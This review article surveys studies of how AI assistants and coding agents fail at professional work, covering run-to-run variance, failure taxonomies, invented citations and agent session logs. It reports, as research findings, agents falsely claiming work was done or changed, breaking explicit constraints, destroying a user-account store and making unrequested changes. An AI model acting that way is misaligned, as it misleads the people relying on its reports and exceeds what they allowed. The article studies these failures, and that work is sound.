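# When an AI assistant fails at professional work: kinds of failure, detection, recovery and reliance

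## What counts as a failure, and how failures are studied

A large language model (a model, for short) is a program that answers written requests in text or computer code. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models, and people use them at work for tasks such as drafting, programming, research and data analysis. The result is often good, but sometimes it is wrong or incomplete, or it answers a different question from the one the user asked. The user then has to notice the problem, decide whether it is worth fixing, and deal with the consequences if the work has already gone to someone else.

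Tie, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Should I Give Up Now?*, watched people rebuild an existing web page with ChatGPT's help. For a 2026 version of the study, they added six professional software developers, who used GPT-5.1. With a screenshot of the page and very little prompting, the developers got a close but unfinished copy. One of them said of correcting it, "The more I try to fix this, the worse it gets." When the developers asked for corrections, the new versions often lost details, skipped necessary setup steps or introduced new bugs.

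The prompt is what the developers typed. The answer depends on the whole context, which is all the text the model has when it answers, including the prompt, the conversation so far, any files and any standing instructions. A plain chat assistant only answers, while an agent is a model that can also act by itself, for example by editing files, running commands or operating other software.

### Why the same request can succeed once and fail the next time

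A model builds its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore get different answers.

Even when engineers switch off the random draw, so that the software always takes the most probable token, answers still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering article from an AI company, explains that computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which changes with traffic, affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The tiny difference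 occasionally changes which token is chosen, and every later token builds on that choice. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) mentions a more mundane cause, which is that a provider may put a new version of a model behind the old name without telling anyone.

To measure how much chance affects results, researchers run each task many times and compare the share of tasks the model passes at least once with the share it passes every time. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a set of financial audit tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of tasks on a single run. Over eight runs, it passed 87% at least once and 44% every time, which leaves 43% that it passed only sometimes and 13% that it never passed. If every task had the same 69% chance of success, the model would pass all eight runs on only about 5% of tasks (0.69 to the eighth power), so chance must affect some tasks more than others. For a task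 the model passes only sometimes, one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

Models differ in consistency as well as in average skill. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test on programming tasks written by experts, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in at least one of five runs on 47 tasks, but in all five runs on only 9. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so at least once on 36 tasks and all five times on 15. Claude Opus 5.5 would therefore suit someone who can run several attempts and check them all, while GPT-6 Astra would be the better choice when a single attempt has to be right.

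The kind of work seems to matter too. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports that OpenAI's older GPT-5.4 completed 91% of a set of business workflow tasks at least once in twenty tries and about 31% all twenty times. On short programming exercises, the same model got 97% right at least once in five tries and 88% right all five times. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, because succeeding twenty times in a row is much harder than succeeding five times in a row.

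In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times and also reworded each instruction in five ways that kept its meaning. Newer models were a good deal more accurate, but consistency from run to run stayed low. Surprisingly, many models still did worse on a reworded instruction, even though most coped well with deliberately broken tools.

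An agent's results can also vary because it chooses a different plan each time. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday tasks on a desktop computer. An agent running on GPT-5 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten tries and about 36% all ten times. The researchers then removed the randomness from three smaller models. Two became more dependable and the third became less so, but all three still failed to repeat many of their successes.

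### What makes a result a failure

Failure is better defined by the effect on the task than by the presence of errors, since an error-free answer can be useless and one with a small error may be good enough. A failure is output that damages the user's task or does not move it forward without extra work. Tie and colleagues rated answers in a similar way. A helpful answer settles the request and lets the user carry on without changing anything. A partially helpful answer contains something of use but needs more prompting or repair. An unhelpful answer does not advance the task because it misleads, leaves out too much or misses the point. The researchers counted partially helpful and unhelpful answers as failures and found 92, or 58% of the cases they coded. They sorted these failures into nine types.

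By this definition, the same answer can be a failure for one person and barely a nuisance for another. In the original sessions, which used GPT-4, one student couldn't put the page online because ChatGPT had left out the step of installing a required software package. An experienced developer would probably have noticed the omission, but the student had little practice in tracing errors and had to ask again several times. Another student uploaded a whole file of code, but ChatGPT didn't produce every part of the target page, so the student had to compare the answer with that page.

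Tie and colleagues separately judged who caused each failure. They attributed it to the user when missing requirements, ambiguous wording or the user's own changes came directly before the breakdown. One student, for instance, renamed a file that ChatGPT's code relied on, and the page broke. They attributed it to ChatGPT when the prompt contained enough detail but the output was still wrong. They called the failure interactional when both contributed. For example, two students wrote "block" to mean a section of the page, but ChatGPT took the word in another sense and produced unrelated code. The word was vague, but ChatGPT could have cleared it up by asking what they meant.

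These labels are the researchers' judgements, made after the event. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues have firmer evidence on how unclear instructions contribute to failure, because they changed the instructions and ran the tasks again. When each instruction spelled out what a successful result had to contain, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent completed three times out of three rose from 45% to 58%. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, it rose from 61% to 67%. Vague requests therefore explain some of the failures, but many remain. The gain is also probably larger than an ordinary user could get, because the researchers took the missing details from the program that scored the tasks, while people at work often don't know what they want until they see a wrong result.

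### Noticing a failure, and relying on the result

The helpfulness scale can count an error as help if the participant never noticed it. Tie and colleagues rated code as helpful if the participant left it in place, and did not revise the rating if the participant replaced the code later.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, call a failure visible if the user openly reacts to it, by correcting the model, complaining or asking again, and invisible if the user does not. In a large set of ChatGPT conversations, 79% of the failures they found were invisible. Some conversations are mixed, as when a user corrects a wrong fact but misses that the model has silently dropped one of the requirements. "Invisible" describes only the user's behaviour, so a failure also counts as invisible when the user sees at once that an answer is worthless, closes the window and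 does the work by hand.

Reliance concerns what the user does with the output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts the definitions that overreliance is accepting incorrect advice and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Good reliance is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly, so a person who accepts everything from a very accurate system gets good results without having that ability. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance more widely, as relying on a model beyond what its abilities warrant. For example, an accountant might copy a figure into a report without checking it, from a model that often gets such figures wrong, and the figure might happen to be right. This would be overreliance only under the wider definition. From here on, overreliance means accepting incorrect output,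 because that is much easier to measure.

### What users themselves report

For *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026), Anthropic invited Claude users to an interview during one week of December 2025, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Unreliability was the most common worry, raised by 26.7%. The category includes invented facts, fake citations and checking so laborious that it defeats the purpose. Asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards what they hoped for, 18.9% gave answers that amounted to "AI hasn't delivered".

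Neither number is a failure rate. The first came from a question about ways AI could develop that would go against the person's values, so the answers include fears as well as experiences. The 18.9% includes people who want things that no chat assistant does, such as emptying the dishwasher. Another count from the same interviews is closer to a measure of experience. In that count, 37% described unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, and about four in five of those had experienced it first-hand. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced it first-hand. As a group, lawyers also reported the highest rate of real benefits to their decisions, so errors had evidently not stopped them from finding the tool useful.

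Anthropic (2025) had earlier used the method with 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative fields. Trust and reliability were the main barrier to use in 79% of the interviews with scientists. Many of their complaints were about the time and mental effort of checking output they remained responsible for. An information security researcher said that having to confirm every detail "kind of defeats the purpose", and a mathematician found that checking used up the time saved. A chemical engineer distrusted answers that changed with the phrasing of the question, which is consistent with what Rabanser and colleagues measured. Still, 91% of the scientists wanted more help from AI in their research, and 86% of the general workforce sample said it saved them time.

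All these people volunteered, and Claude, which Anthropic sells, both ran the interviews and sorted the answers. The large survey reached only active users, so it missed anyone who had given up on Claude, and the interviewer asked about hopes before concerns. Both probably made the results more positive. The professionals came through crowdworker platforms (websites where people take on small paid tasks), and Anthropic warns that this may have favoured positive or experienced users.

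### What each kind of evidence can miss

Interviews capture only the failures that people noticed and remember, and people's accounts of their own habits can be inaccurate. Of the professionals interviewed, 65% said AI mainly worked alongside them and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. In records of Claude conversations, the figures were 47% and 49%. Anthropic offers several explanations, including that people rework the output after the chat ends, so the gap does not prove that the interviewees were wrong.

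Logs of real conversations don't depend on memory, but they don't show what happened after the chat, such as whether the user pasted the answer into a contract or threw it away. Potts and Sudhof used 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for the release of their chats. That condition probably kept out a lot of confidential work. There were too many conversations for people to read closely, so models labelled them. Two models that read the transcripts directly agreed on 86% of cases. When they judged instead from a shared list of signals, such as "user corrects the AI", agreement rose to 94%. The labels may have improved, but two models judging from the same short list will tend to agree whether or not the list is right.

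Old logs also contain answers from older models, so Potts and Sudhof sent 2,000 of the original prompts to four newer models. Such a rerun can show whether the new answers are better, but not whether users would have caught the remaining errors, because no user replied to the new answers.

Observed sessions fill some of these gaps, since the researcher sees the screen and hears the person think aloud, but the samples are small. The main analysis by Tie and colleagues covers 26 people, 21 of them students, who all did one web development task with no time limit and no client waiting. Their findings are good evidence that a certain kind of breakdown happens, but weak evidence of how often it happens in an office.

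Researchers can repeat simulated tasks exactly, which is how they measured run-to-run variation, but people have to write the answer keys and can make mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues used a customer-service test in which earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, measured accuracy rose significantly. If the key is wrong, a model that solves the task correctly is scored as both mistaken and overconfident.

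Published cases, such as court rulings and news reports, show real harm in detail. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* draws on 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and counts an entry as overreliance only when three models all label it that way. Such a collection contains only what somebody noticed and thought worth reporting. It doesn't record how often people relied on the same systems without harm, so it can't be used to calculate how often reliance leads to harm.

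## How a model's answers fail

The most detailed list of ways an answer can fail comes from Tie and colleagues. In their original web page sessions, 21 students and 5 professional developers each tried to reproduce a finished page they could see, from a profile picture at the top to a form that saved what a visitor typed. The page needed HTML, which sets out the parts of a page, CSS, which controls how they look, and JavaScript, which makes them respond to clicks. Most of the students knew little about building web pages, which the researchers intended because professional developers had told them that working with unfamiliar code is routine.

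Participants could search the web and upload screenshots or files. They got a short introduction to ChatGPT but no training in writing prompts, because the researchers wanted to see ordinary use. An experienced user would probably have avoided some of the failures. The students used GPT-4 and the professionals used GPT-4o, both of which OpenAI has since replaced.

The counts for the nine failure types add up to 150 across 92 failure cases, so some answers evidently failed in more than one way. The counts are safer to use than the published percentages, which don't all use the same total (24 labels appear as 17%, but 21 labels appear as 24%).

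### The nine types

Incomplete answers were the most common failure, with 36 labels. They tended to follow large requests, in which a participant uploaded all the code or a screenshot and expected the whole page back. ChatGPT returned only part of it, and the participant had to work out what was missing.

A precondition is missing when ChatGPT leaves out a step that has to come first, such as installing the software package that one student needed to put the page online. The code itself may be fine. Users can spot an incomplete answer by comparing it with their request, but a missing precondition is harder to spot because the setup step wasn't in the request.

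Only 5 labels were for erroneous answers, which contain faulty code or false information. In one case, a participant asked for a footer and ChatGPT put it on the page as a column. Five is probably an undercount, because an error that the participant didn't notice could be mistaken for help.

Some answers failed because they were overwhelming or overcomplicated. Overwhelming answers were very long and had no clear steps. This often happened when a participant asked for a small edit and ChatGPT wrote out all the code again. One participant wanted to give up when they had to search through the code for the places to change. Overcomplicated answers used an advanced method where a simple one would do. A student who asked how to change the size of some text got a CSS rule that selects items by their position in a list, when one plain line would have been enough. ChatGPT didn't explain the choice,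 so the student couldn't tell whether it was a good one.

Incorrect images were rare. Two participants asked for a picture of what their code would produce, and ChatGPT drew something misleading or incomplete when it should have told them it couldn't do this.

The other three types concern the conversation. The first is losing the context. One participant got code for inserting a profile picture and later asked for specific values for its width and position, but ChatGPT answered as if the subject were new, so the participant had to explain everything again. The second is an irrelevant answer, as when two students wrote "block" for a section of the page and got unrelated code. Finally, ChatGPT sometimes gave the same answer after the user had changed the prompt. A professional developer who had this happen couldn't tell whether the problem was the prompts or ChatGPT.

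Users who look only for mistakes would miss most of the failures on this list, since many of these answers would have been fine for somebody else. They also have to check whether the answer fits their request and whether they can use it.

### Twelve causes

To find out why an answer had failed, the researchers compared conversations in which people had asked for similar things. If one person got working code and another didn't, the researchers looked for differences in the earlier messages, the answer and what the person did next. They found twelve causes, five on the user's side and seven on ChatGPT's, and again one failure could have several.

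Vague requests were the most frequent cause on the user's side, with 22 labels. One participant asked "How do I create a webpage in HTML?" and got a long, general answer that was little help with their page. Another 14 labels were for requests too large for a single answer, and 11 were for participants who lacked the words for what they needed. This last problem is hard to overcome because the missing term is often the one that would produce a useful answer. Participants also missed important details when skimming an answer (5 labels) or accidentally broke working code (2), like the student who renamed a file.

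ChatGPT's most frequent fault, with 21 labels, was failing to show where in the existing code a change belonged. It often wrote a new section, which the participant then had to fit into the page. It also lost track of the conversation (18 labels), mishandled files (16) and ignored instructions (16). In one conversation, it switched between the file names "style.css" and "styles.css", and a page that links to one won't load the other.

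Another 15 labels marked answers pitched at the wrong level. One student got the advanced CSS rule, while another with about as much experience got a simple solution. In 9 cases ChatGPT produced incorrect or conflicting code without checking it, and sometimes the code contradicted its explanation. The remaining 4 arose because ChatGPT couldn't display or check what a page would look like.

In total, the researchers assigned 54 labels to the user's side and 99 to ChatGPT's. The exact split isn't very meaningful, because it depends on how they defined the categories. Many failures also began with an unclear request and then continued because ChatGPT lost the context or didn't act on the correction.

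It is hard to infer a failure's cause from its type. An incomplete answer can result from a vague request, an oversized one, careless reading or ChatGPT's trouble with files. Helpful and unhelpful answers didn't differ significantly in length, and Tie and colleagues conclude that the trouble lay in how people processed the answers. They may be right, but the comparison groups all failures together, so incomplete answers could easily hide an effect of length among the overwhelming ones.

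### What changed with a newer model

The six professional developers who did the same task with GPT-5.1 got better first answers, which set out the preparatory steps more clearly. All nine types of failure still appeared, mostly after the developers began asking for corrections. The model still tended to rewrite all the code when asked for a small change, and it sometimes reported a change when the code was identical to the previous version.

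The table gives the counts from both rounds. Its last column shows how many labels six people would have produced at the rate of the original 26.

| Type of failure | GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 26 people | GPT-5.1, 6 people | Six people at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete answer | 36 | 10 | 8.3 |
| Missing precondition | 19 | 6 | 4.4 |
| Erroneous answer | 5 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Overwhelming answer | 21 | 5 | 4.8 |
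| Overcomplicated answer | 19 | 1 | 4.4 |
| Incorrect image | 3 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Lost context | 24 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Irrelevant answer | 7 | 10 | 1.6 |
| No change after a changed prompt | 16 | 15 | 3.7 |

Most rows are close to the old rate. The clearest exception is the last row, where six people produced almost as many labels as 26 had before. The related cause, ignored instructions, came up 12 times. Irrelevant answers rose too, and overcomplicated answers nearly disappeared.

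These results support only limited conclusions. The original group consisted mainly of students, while all six new participants were professionals, and an answer that seems overcomplicated to a student may look normal to a professional. The drop from 19 to 1 could therefore come from the change in participants as much as from the model. A single developer who keeps rewording the same request can also supply many of the 15 labels in the last row. The researchers also applied their existing list to the new sessions, which made them likely to find the same types again, although they did look for new ones.

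Six people are also too few to show much about how common a problem is. A problem that affects one developer in ten would affect nobody in a group of six about half the time (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53).

GPT-5.1 also introduced a problem that doesn't fit the list well. It ended many answers by suggesting what to do next, and one developer spent more than 20 minutes trying to add animations that the page didn't need. Each answer may have been reasonable in itself, but the animations weren't part of the task.

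### Do the same failures occur in other professions?

Two large tests can help show how a model's answers fail, because people who knew the work explained why they had rejected the model's version. One of them, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), used tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and industrial engineering. Professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. The comparisons covered 220 tasks, which took an expert almost seven hours each on average.

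Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished projects for *Remote Labor Index*, most of them from freelancers, in fields including architecture, product design, video and data analysis. Half the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Agents got the client's brief and files, and evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

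In the Remote Labor Index, 35.7% of the agents' deliverables were incomplete. For example, some lacked source files, and a video ran for 8 seconds instead of the 8 minutes the client had asked for. In GDPval, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 often wrote that they would provide a file and then didn't.

Experts rejected work from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 most often because the models had ignored instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 ignored instructions least often, and experts rejected its work mainly for its formatting. All four models sometimes invented data or miscalculated, but these errors weren't the main reason for rejection.

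Poor quality affected 45.6% of the deliverables in the Remote Labor Index, more than any other problem. The evaluators saw drawings made of basic geometric shapes, robotic voice-overs, and web games that worked but looked amateurish. Mazeika and colleagues first tried scoring each project against a detailed list of requirements, but gave this up because work could meet every requirement and still fall short of professional standards. A user who checks an answer only against the brief could miss poor quality for the same reason.

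Models also make mistakes in the files they produce. In the Remote Labor Index, 17.6% of deliverables had corrupt, empty or unusable files, and 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house that looked different in each view. (A deliverable could have both problems.) More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 made for GDPval contained stray black squares. The squares disappeared when the researchers told GPT-5 to turn its files into images and inspect them, but the rate of serious formatting errors in its slides fell only from 86% to 64%. These faults don't show in a chat window, so the user has to open the file to find them.

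An answer can lose to a human expert's and still be usable without extra work. Patwardhan and colleagues asked a second group of experts to review the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In another 23%, the second expert preferred GPT-5's version. The remaining ratings, about half, were for work that was usable but weaker than the human's.

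Both tests probably understate the failures that start with an unclear request. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. Reviewers rated 89% of the GDPval tasks as well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data in the files, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the context.

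### Newer results

Models have improved a lot on both tests. In the original GDPval results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with human experts. The best model has since reached about 74%. *GDPval-AA v2.1*, a newer ranking by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, scores models relative to each other. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, just ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. These gaps are too small to help anyone choose between the three, and the scores don't measure how often a professional would accept the work.

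When the Remote Labor Index was released in October 2025, the best agent tested produced acceptable work for 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, reports rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The best success rate rose sixfold in less than a year, but that agent still fell short on more than four in five projects. The results probably differ from GDPval's because many of the index's freelance projects call for 3D models, animation or sound.

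The *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard from Scale Labs, the company that runs the evaluations, lists these newer models' scores beside a breakdown of failures by type from 2025. The older percentages, such as the 17.6% for corrupt files, may not apply to newer models like Claude Fable 5.

The newer examples show that some failures have become harder to see. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture would have been pleased. Claude Fable 5's design for an engagement ring was much better than earlier attempts, but a closer look showed crude prongs around the stone.

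Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models, including the strongest of November 2026, on tasks from its own work. None did them as well as Epoch expects of its employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

### Invented sources, and real ones that don't support the claim

None of the nine types from the web page study covers false references, because building a web page doesn't require references. In law, research, journalism and consulting, false references may be the failure people fear most. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists fifteen failures drawn from earlier research, with invented content first. Several of the others match failures in the web page sessions, including lost context, ignored constraints and guessing at the meaning of an ambiguous request. Vinay is particularly concerned that invented content gives no error signal.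 Faulty code often fails when run, but a report with an invented reference looks the same as one with a real reference.

A false reference either cites something the model made up, such as an article, quotation or court case, or cites a real source that doesn't support the claim. The real source may be about something else, or it may contain a weaker version of the claim, or even the opposite. A fabricated source is usually easy to expose because a search for it finds nothing, but to find out whether a real source supports the claim, the user has to read the relevant passage.

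In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues offer a two-part explanation. The first part concerns the initial training, in which a model learns to continue huge amounts of text. Some facts, such as spellings, follow patterns that a model can learn from many examples. Others are arbitrary, such as birthdays, which a model can only know by learning each person's date. They prove that if a model's probabilities fit the training text well after this training, the share of arbitrary facts it gets wrong will be at least roughly the share that appear only once in the text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

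The same reasoning seems to apply to references. They follow a very regular format of authors, title, journal and year, so a model learns to produce it perfectly. But the details are nearly as arbitrary as birthdays, and those of a minor article or court case may appear in the training text only once or never. The likely result is a perfectly formatted reference to a source that doesn't exist.

Later training doesn't teach models to admit ignorance, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score their answers. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, so a model will tend to score higher if it always guesses than if it admits ignorance.

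OpenAI's summary of the paper compares two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model looks slightly better if only correct answers count, but it was wrong almost three times as often.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and telling the model how many. If a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure, the penalty for a wrong answer has to be nine points, because at exactly 90% the expected gain (0.9 × 1) then equals the expected loss (0.1 × 9). Below 90%, "I don't know" scores better.

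Letting a model search a collection of real documents before it answers helps prevent fabricated sources, but is less effective against citing real sources that don't support the claim. *Hallucination-Free?*, a study by researchers at Stanford and Yale, showed this by testing legal research tools available in 2024 from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search the companies' own databases. Depending on the tool, 17% to 33% of answers to about 200 legal questions contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what the tool had written. The rate for GPT-4, working without such a database, was 43%.

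The tools' errors included relying on overturned decisions and mistaking one party's argument for the court's ruling. With either error, the link leads to a real decision, which may well reassure the user. These percentages are for 2024 products and shouldn't be used as error rates for current ones. With current products too, a real source may not support the claim, and lawyers who have filed invented cases in court had usually not even checked that the cases existed.

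### Signs of each failure

The table lists the nine types of failure from the web page sessions and further types from other professions. Some signs are visible in the answer itself, but others appear only when the user opens a file, follows a reference or tries to use the result.

| Type of failure | Sign that a user can look for |
|---|---|
| Incomplete answer | Ticking off the request point by point leaves something over, or a file is much shorter than it should be |
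| Missing precondition | The instructions look right but fail at the first step, often with a message that something isn't installed, found or permitted |
| Erroneous answer | The result doesn't work, or a figure differs when the user recalculates it |
| Overwhelming answer | The user asked for a small change and can't find it in the output |
| Overcomplicated answer | The method uses terms or tools that the user has never needed for this kind of task, with no reason given |
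| Incorrect image | Details in the picture don't match the file, plan or data that it is supposed to show |
| Lost context | The answer contradicts an earlier decision or asks for information that the user has already given |
| Irrelevant answer | The answer uses a key word from the request in a different sense |
| No change after a changed prompt | The new version matches the old one when the user compares them side by side, even if the model reports a change |
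| Poor professional quality | Every item in the brief is there, but the user would be embarrassed to send it to a client |
| Unusable file or bad formatting | The file won't open, or the opened file has blank pages, stray symbols or text that runs off the page |
| Inconsistent parts | The same name, total or object differs between two pages, files or views |
| Fabricated source | A search for the exact title, quotation or case number finds nothing, or finds a different work |
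| Real source that doesn't support the claim | The source exists, but the cited passage is about something else, makes a weaker claim or reports somebody's argument as a finding |

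## How agents fail when they carry out the work themselves

An agent works in a loop. The model writes a command or an edit, the software around it carries this out and adds the result to the context, and the model writes the next step. A user can ignore a bad chat answer, but an agent may have changed dozens of files by the time it reports back, and many of those changes may depend on one early mistake.

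*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to build a website inside an existing repository, a project folder that keeps a history of its files. The agent, which ran on GPT-5, tried to move into that folder at its second step. The command failed without an error message, and the agent carried on as if it had worked, building the whole site in the wrong place. The first visible sign of trouble came at step 23, when the agent tried to save the pages to the repository's history and got a message that it wasn't in a repository. A user who had handed over the whole task might see only the result, whereas typing the commands by hand, with advice from a chat assistant, would have given them many chances to notice where the files were going.

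### Looking for failures in real coding sessions

That run was a test with no user present. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines ordinary work, using records of 20,574 sessions between software developers and coding agents. The sessions come from 1,639 repositories and run from September 2024 to April 2026. Some developers had published their chat histories with their code, and others had agreed to share theirs through a logging tool. About 12,200 sessions took place in a code editor such as Cursor, and the rest took place on the command line, where developers type instructions to a program such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

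The researchers looked for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant and the developer then pushed back, so every episode is a visible failure in Potts and Sudhof's sense. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each session and proposed 29,896 episodes. In a second pass, it removed those in which the developer had shown no dissatisfaction or the log didn't contain enough evidence for the claim. For example, some claims were about a skipped step that the agent might have carried out without the log recording it. This left 16,118 episodes. Two human experts read 200 of these and accepted 93%.

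GPT-5.4 also labelled each episode by symptom, cause and severity. On a sample of 100, it matched the experts' agreed symptoms 84% of the time, but their causes only 72% and their severity ratings 64%. The experts didn't always agree with each other on causes and severity, so the figures for symptoms are more reliable than the others.

The logs leave out every fault that a developer fixed silently or never noticed. Developers will probably complain when the agent ignores an explicit instruction, but they may just fix a small bug by hand. Ignored instructions therefore probably make up a larger share of the failures in the logs than of all failures. People who publish their chat histories also tend to be early adopters, and the logs contain little of the work that companies keep private.

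### Seven symptoms

About 30% of the episodes carry more than one symptom label, which is why the percentages below add up to more than 100.

Broken constraints are the most common symptom (38.33%). One developer wanted a minimal database change to let a single column be empty, and the agent turned it into a full migration procedure. Other developers told their agents to stop asking for confirmation, or to mark a task as done only after approval, and had to repeat themselves. In a much worse case, a developer wanted to let people log in without a password. The agent replaced the store of user accounts and destroyed the existing data, and its next plan would have deleted the store again. The labels can be rather loose, though. This category covers explicit constraints, but Tang and colleagues say the agent in the last case broke one it should have inferred after the first loss.

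When an agent misreads the developer's intent (26.95%), its interpretation is usually reasonable. For example, a developer asked whether a page of memes could have pagination, meaning numbered pages or something similar. The agent made the page load more items as the user scrolled, and the developer had to ask how to get to the next page.

In false completion reports (22.58%), an agent says that work is done, tested or working when it isn't. One developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent reported that all ten parts were complete. The developer tried the feature and immediately got an error, because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

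In a faulty implementation (17.82%), the agent attempts the right task but gets it wrong. One agent, asked for more tests of a function that interprets years, wrote a test that expected 1961 where the function returned 1936. The function was working as designed, and the agent had misunderstood its rule. A quarter of the episodes with this label damaged the project, for example by leaving a program that no longer ran.

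In a wrong diagnosis (11.56%), the agent misunderstands the state of the project rather than the request, as it does with misread intent. In one case, a developer pasted in error messages naming particular files. The agent answered that those files no longer existed and blamed out-of-date settings at the hosting service. When the developer ran the process again, the same files produced the same errors.

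Agents also do work that nobody requested (10.20%). A developer preparing a presentation asked why slide 2 was in landscape format. The agent treated the question as a complaint and changed the shape of the slides, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. Agents often took a question as permission to make changes, or a small task as permission to make large ones. About 39% of these episodes were also labeled as misread intent.

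Faulty commands are rare (2.87%). In one session, the agent joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's version of PowerShell, a Windows command program, didn't accept. Errors like this tend to produce a message straight away, so they are easier to catch than a wrong diagnosis.

### Why the agents went wrong

The most common cause label, at 36.49% of episodes, is failure to follow an instruction that the agent had clearly received. This label appears mostly with broken constraints, and it doesn't explain them well because it mostly restates that the agent didn't follow an instruction. In another 26.85% of episodes, the cause was not clear from the log. That share rises to about half for faulty implementations and false completion reports, probably because the explanation lies in files or test results that the log doesn't contain.

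Vague instructions account for 15.36% overall and 44% of the episodes with misread intent. Acting before looking at enough of the project accounts for 11.11% overall and 41% of the wrong diagnoses. The smaller causes are going beyond the request (9.47%), losing earlier context (4.30%) and letting a default habit override an explicit preference (2.44%). In the last category, some agents refused to use a model the developer had named because their outdated knowledge didn't include it.

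If these labels are roughly right, clearer instructions would prevent only a minority of the episodes. That fits what Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found when they clarified the instructions for desktop tasks.

Zhao and colleagues traced causes more closely, because they had complete records of every step. In 1,184 failed test runs, they looked for the error that determined the failure. In 57.9% of the runs, the agent already had the information it needed to avoid this error but ignored, forgot or misread it. The most common type of error (30.7%) was acting on an assumption without checking it. In 32.8% of the runs, the agent lacked the necessary knowledge or skill.

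One agent, for instance, had to create a shared folder in a particular location. It tried to use sudo, a program that runs commands with extra permissions, and got a message that sudo wasn't installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder there and created it somewhere else. It later checked the access rules on this misplaced folder and found them all correct.

Some failures have causes outside the agent. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) classified 1,196 failures from problem reports and code changes on GitHub, a website where developers share and discuss code. It attributed 51.7% to the agent and 47.5% to outside conditions, such as an online service that was unavailable or had changed. A user may see the same failed request in either case, but rewording the prompt will not fix an unavailable service.

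Zhao and colleagues attributed only 9.4% of the failures they studied to the environment. The two figures don't really conflict, because the test runs took place in controlled environments and the researchers left out runs that ended abnormally. People also use GitHub to report broken software, so its records probably contain more technical faults than ordinary use would. The reports that Li and colleagues used go only to mid-2025.

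Failures tend to recur within a project. After a session with at least one failure, 51.9% of the next sessions in the same repository also had one, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. Some of this difference may reflect harder projects or developers who complain more readily. Faulty commands were especially likely to recur, perhaps because nobody had told the agent what kind of system it was running on.

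### How much harm the failures did

In 90.50% of the episodes, the developer lost only time, effort or trust. Another 8.44% did damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes (0.07%) did damage that was hard to reverse. For most of the remainder, the log didn't show what had happened. About three quarters of the damage was in the code itself, for example a program that would no longer start.

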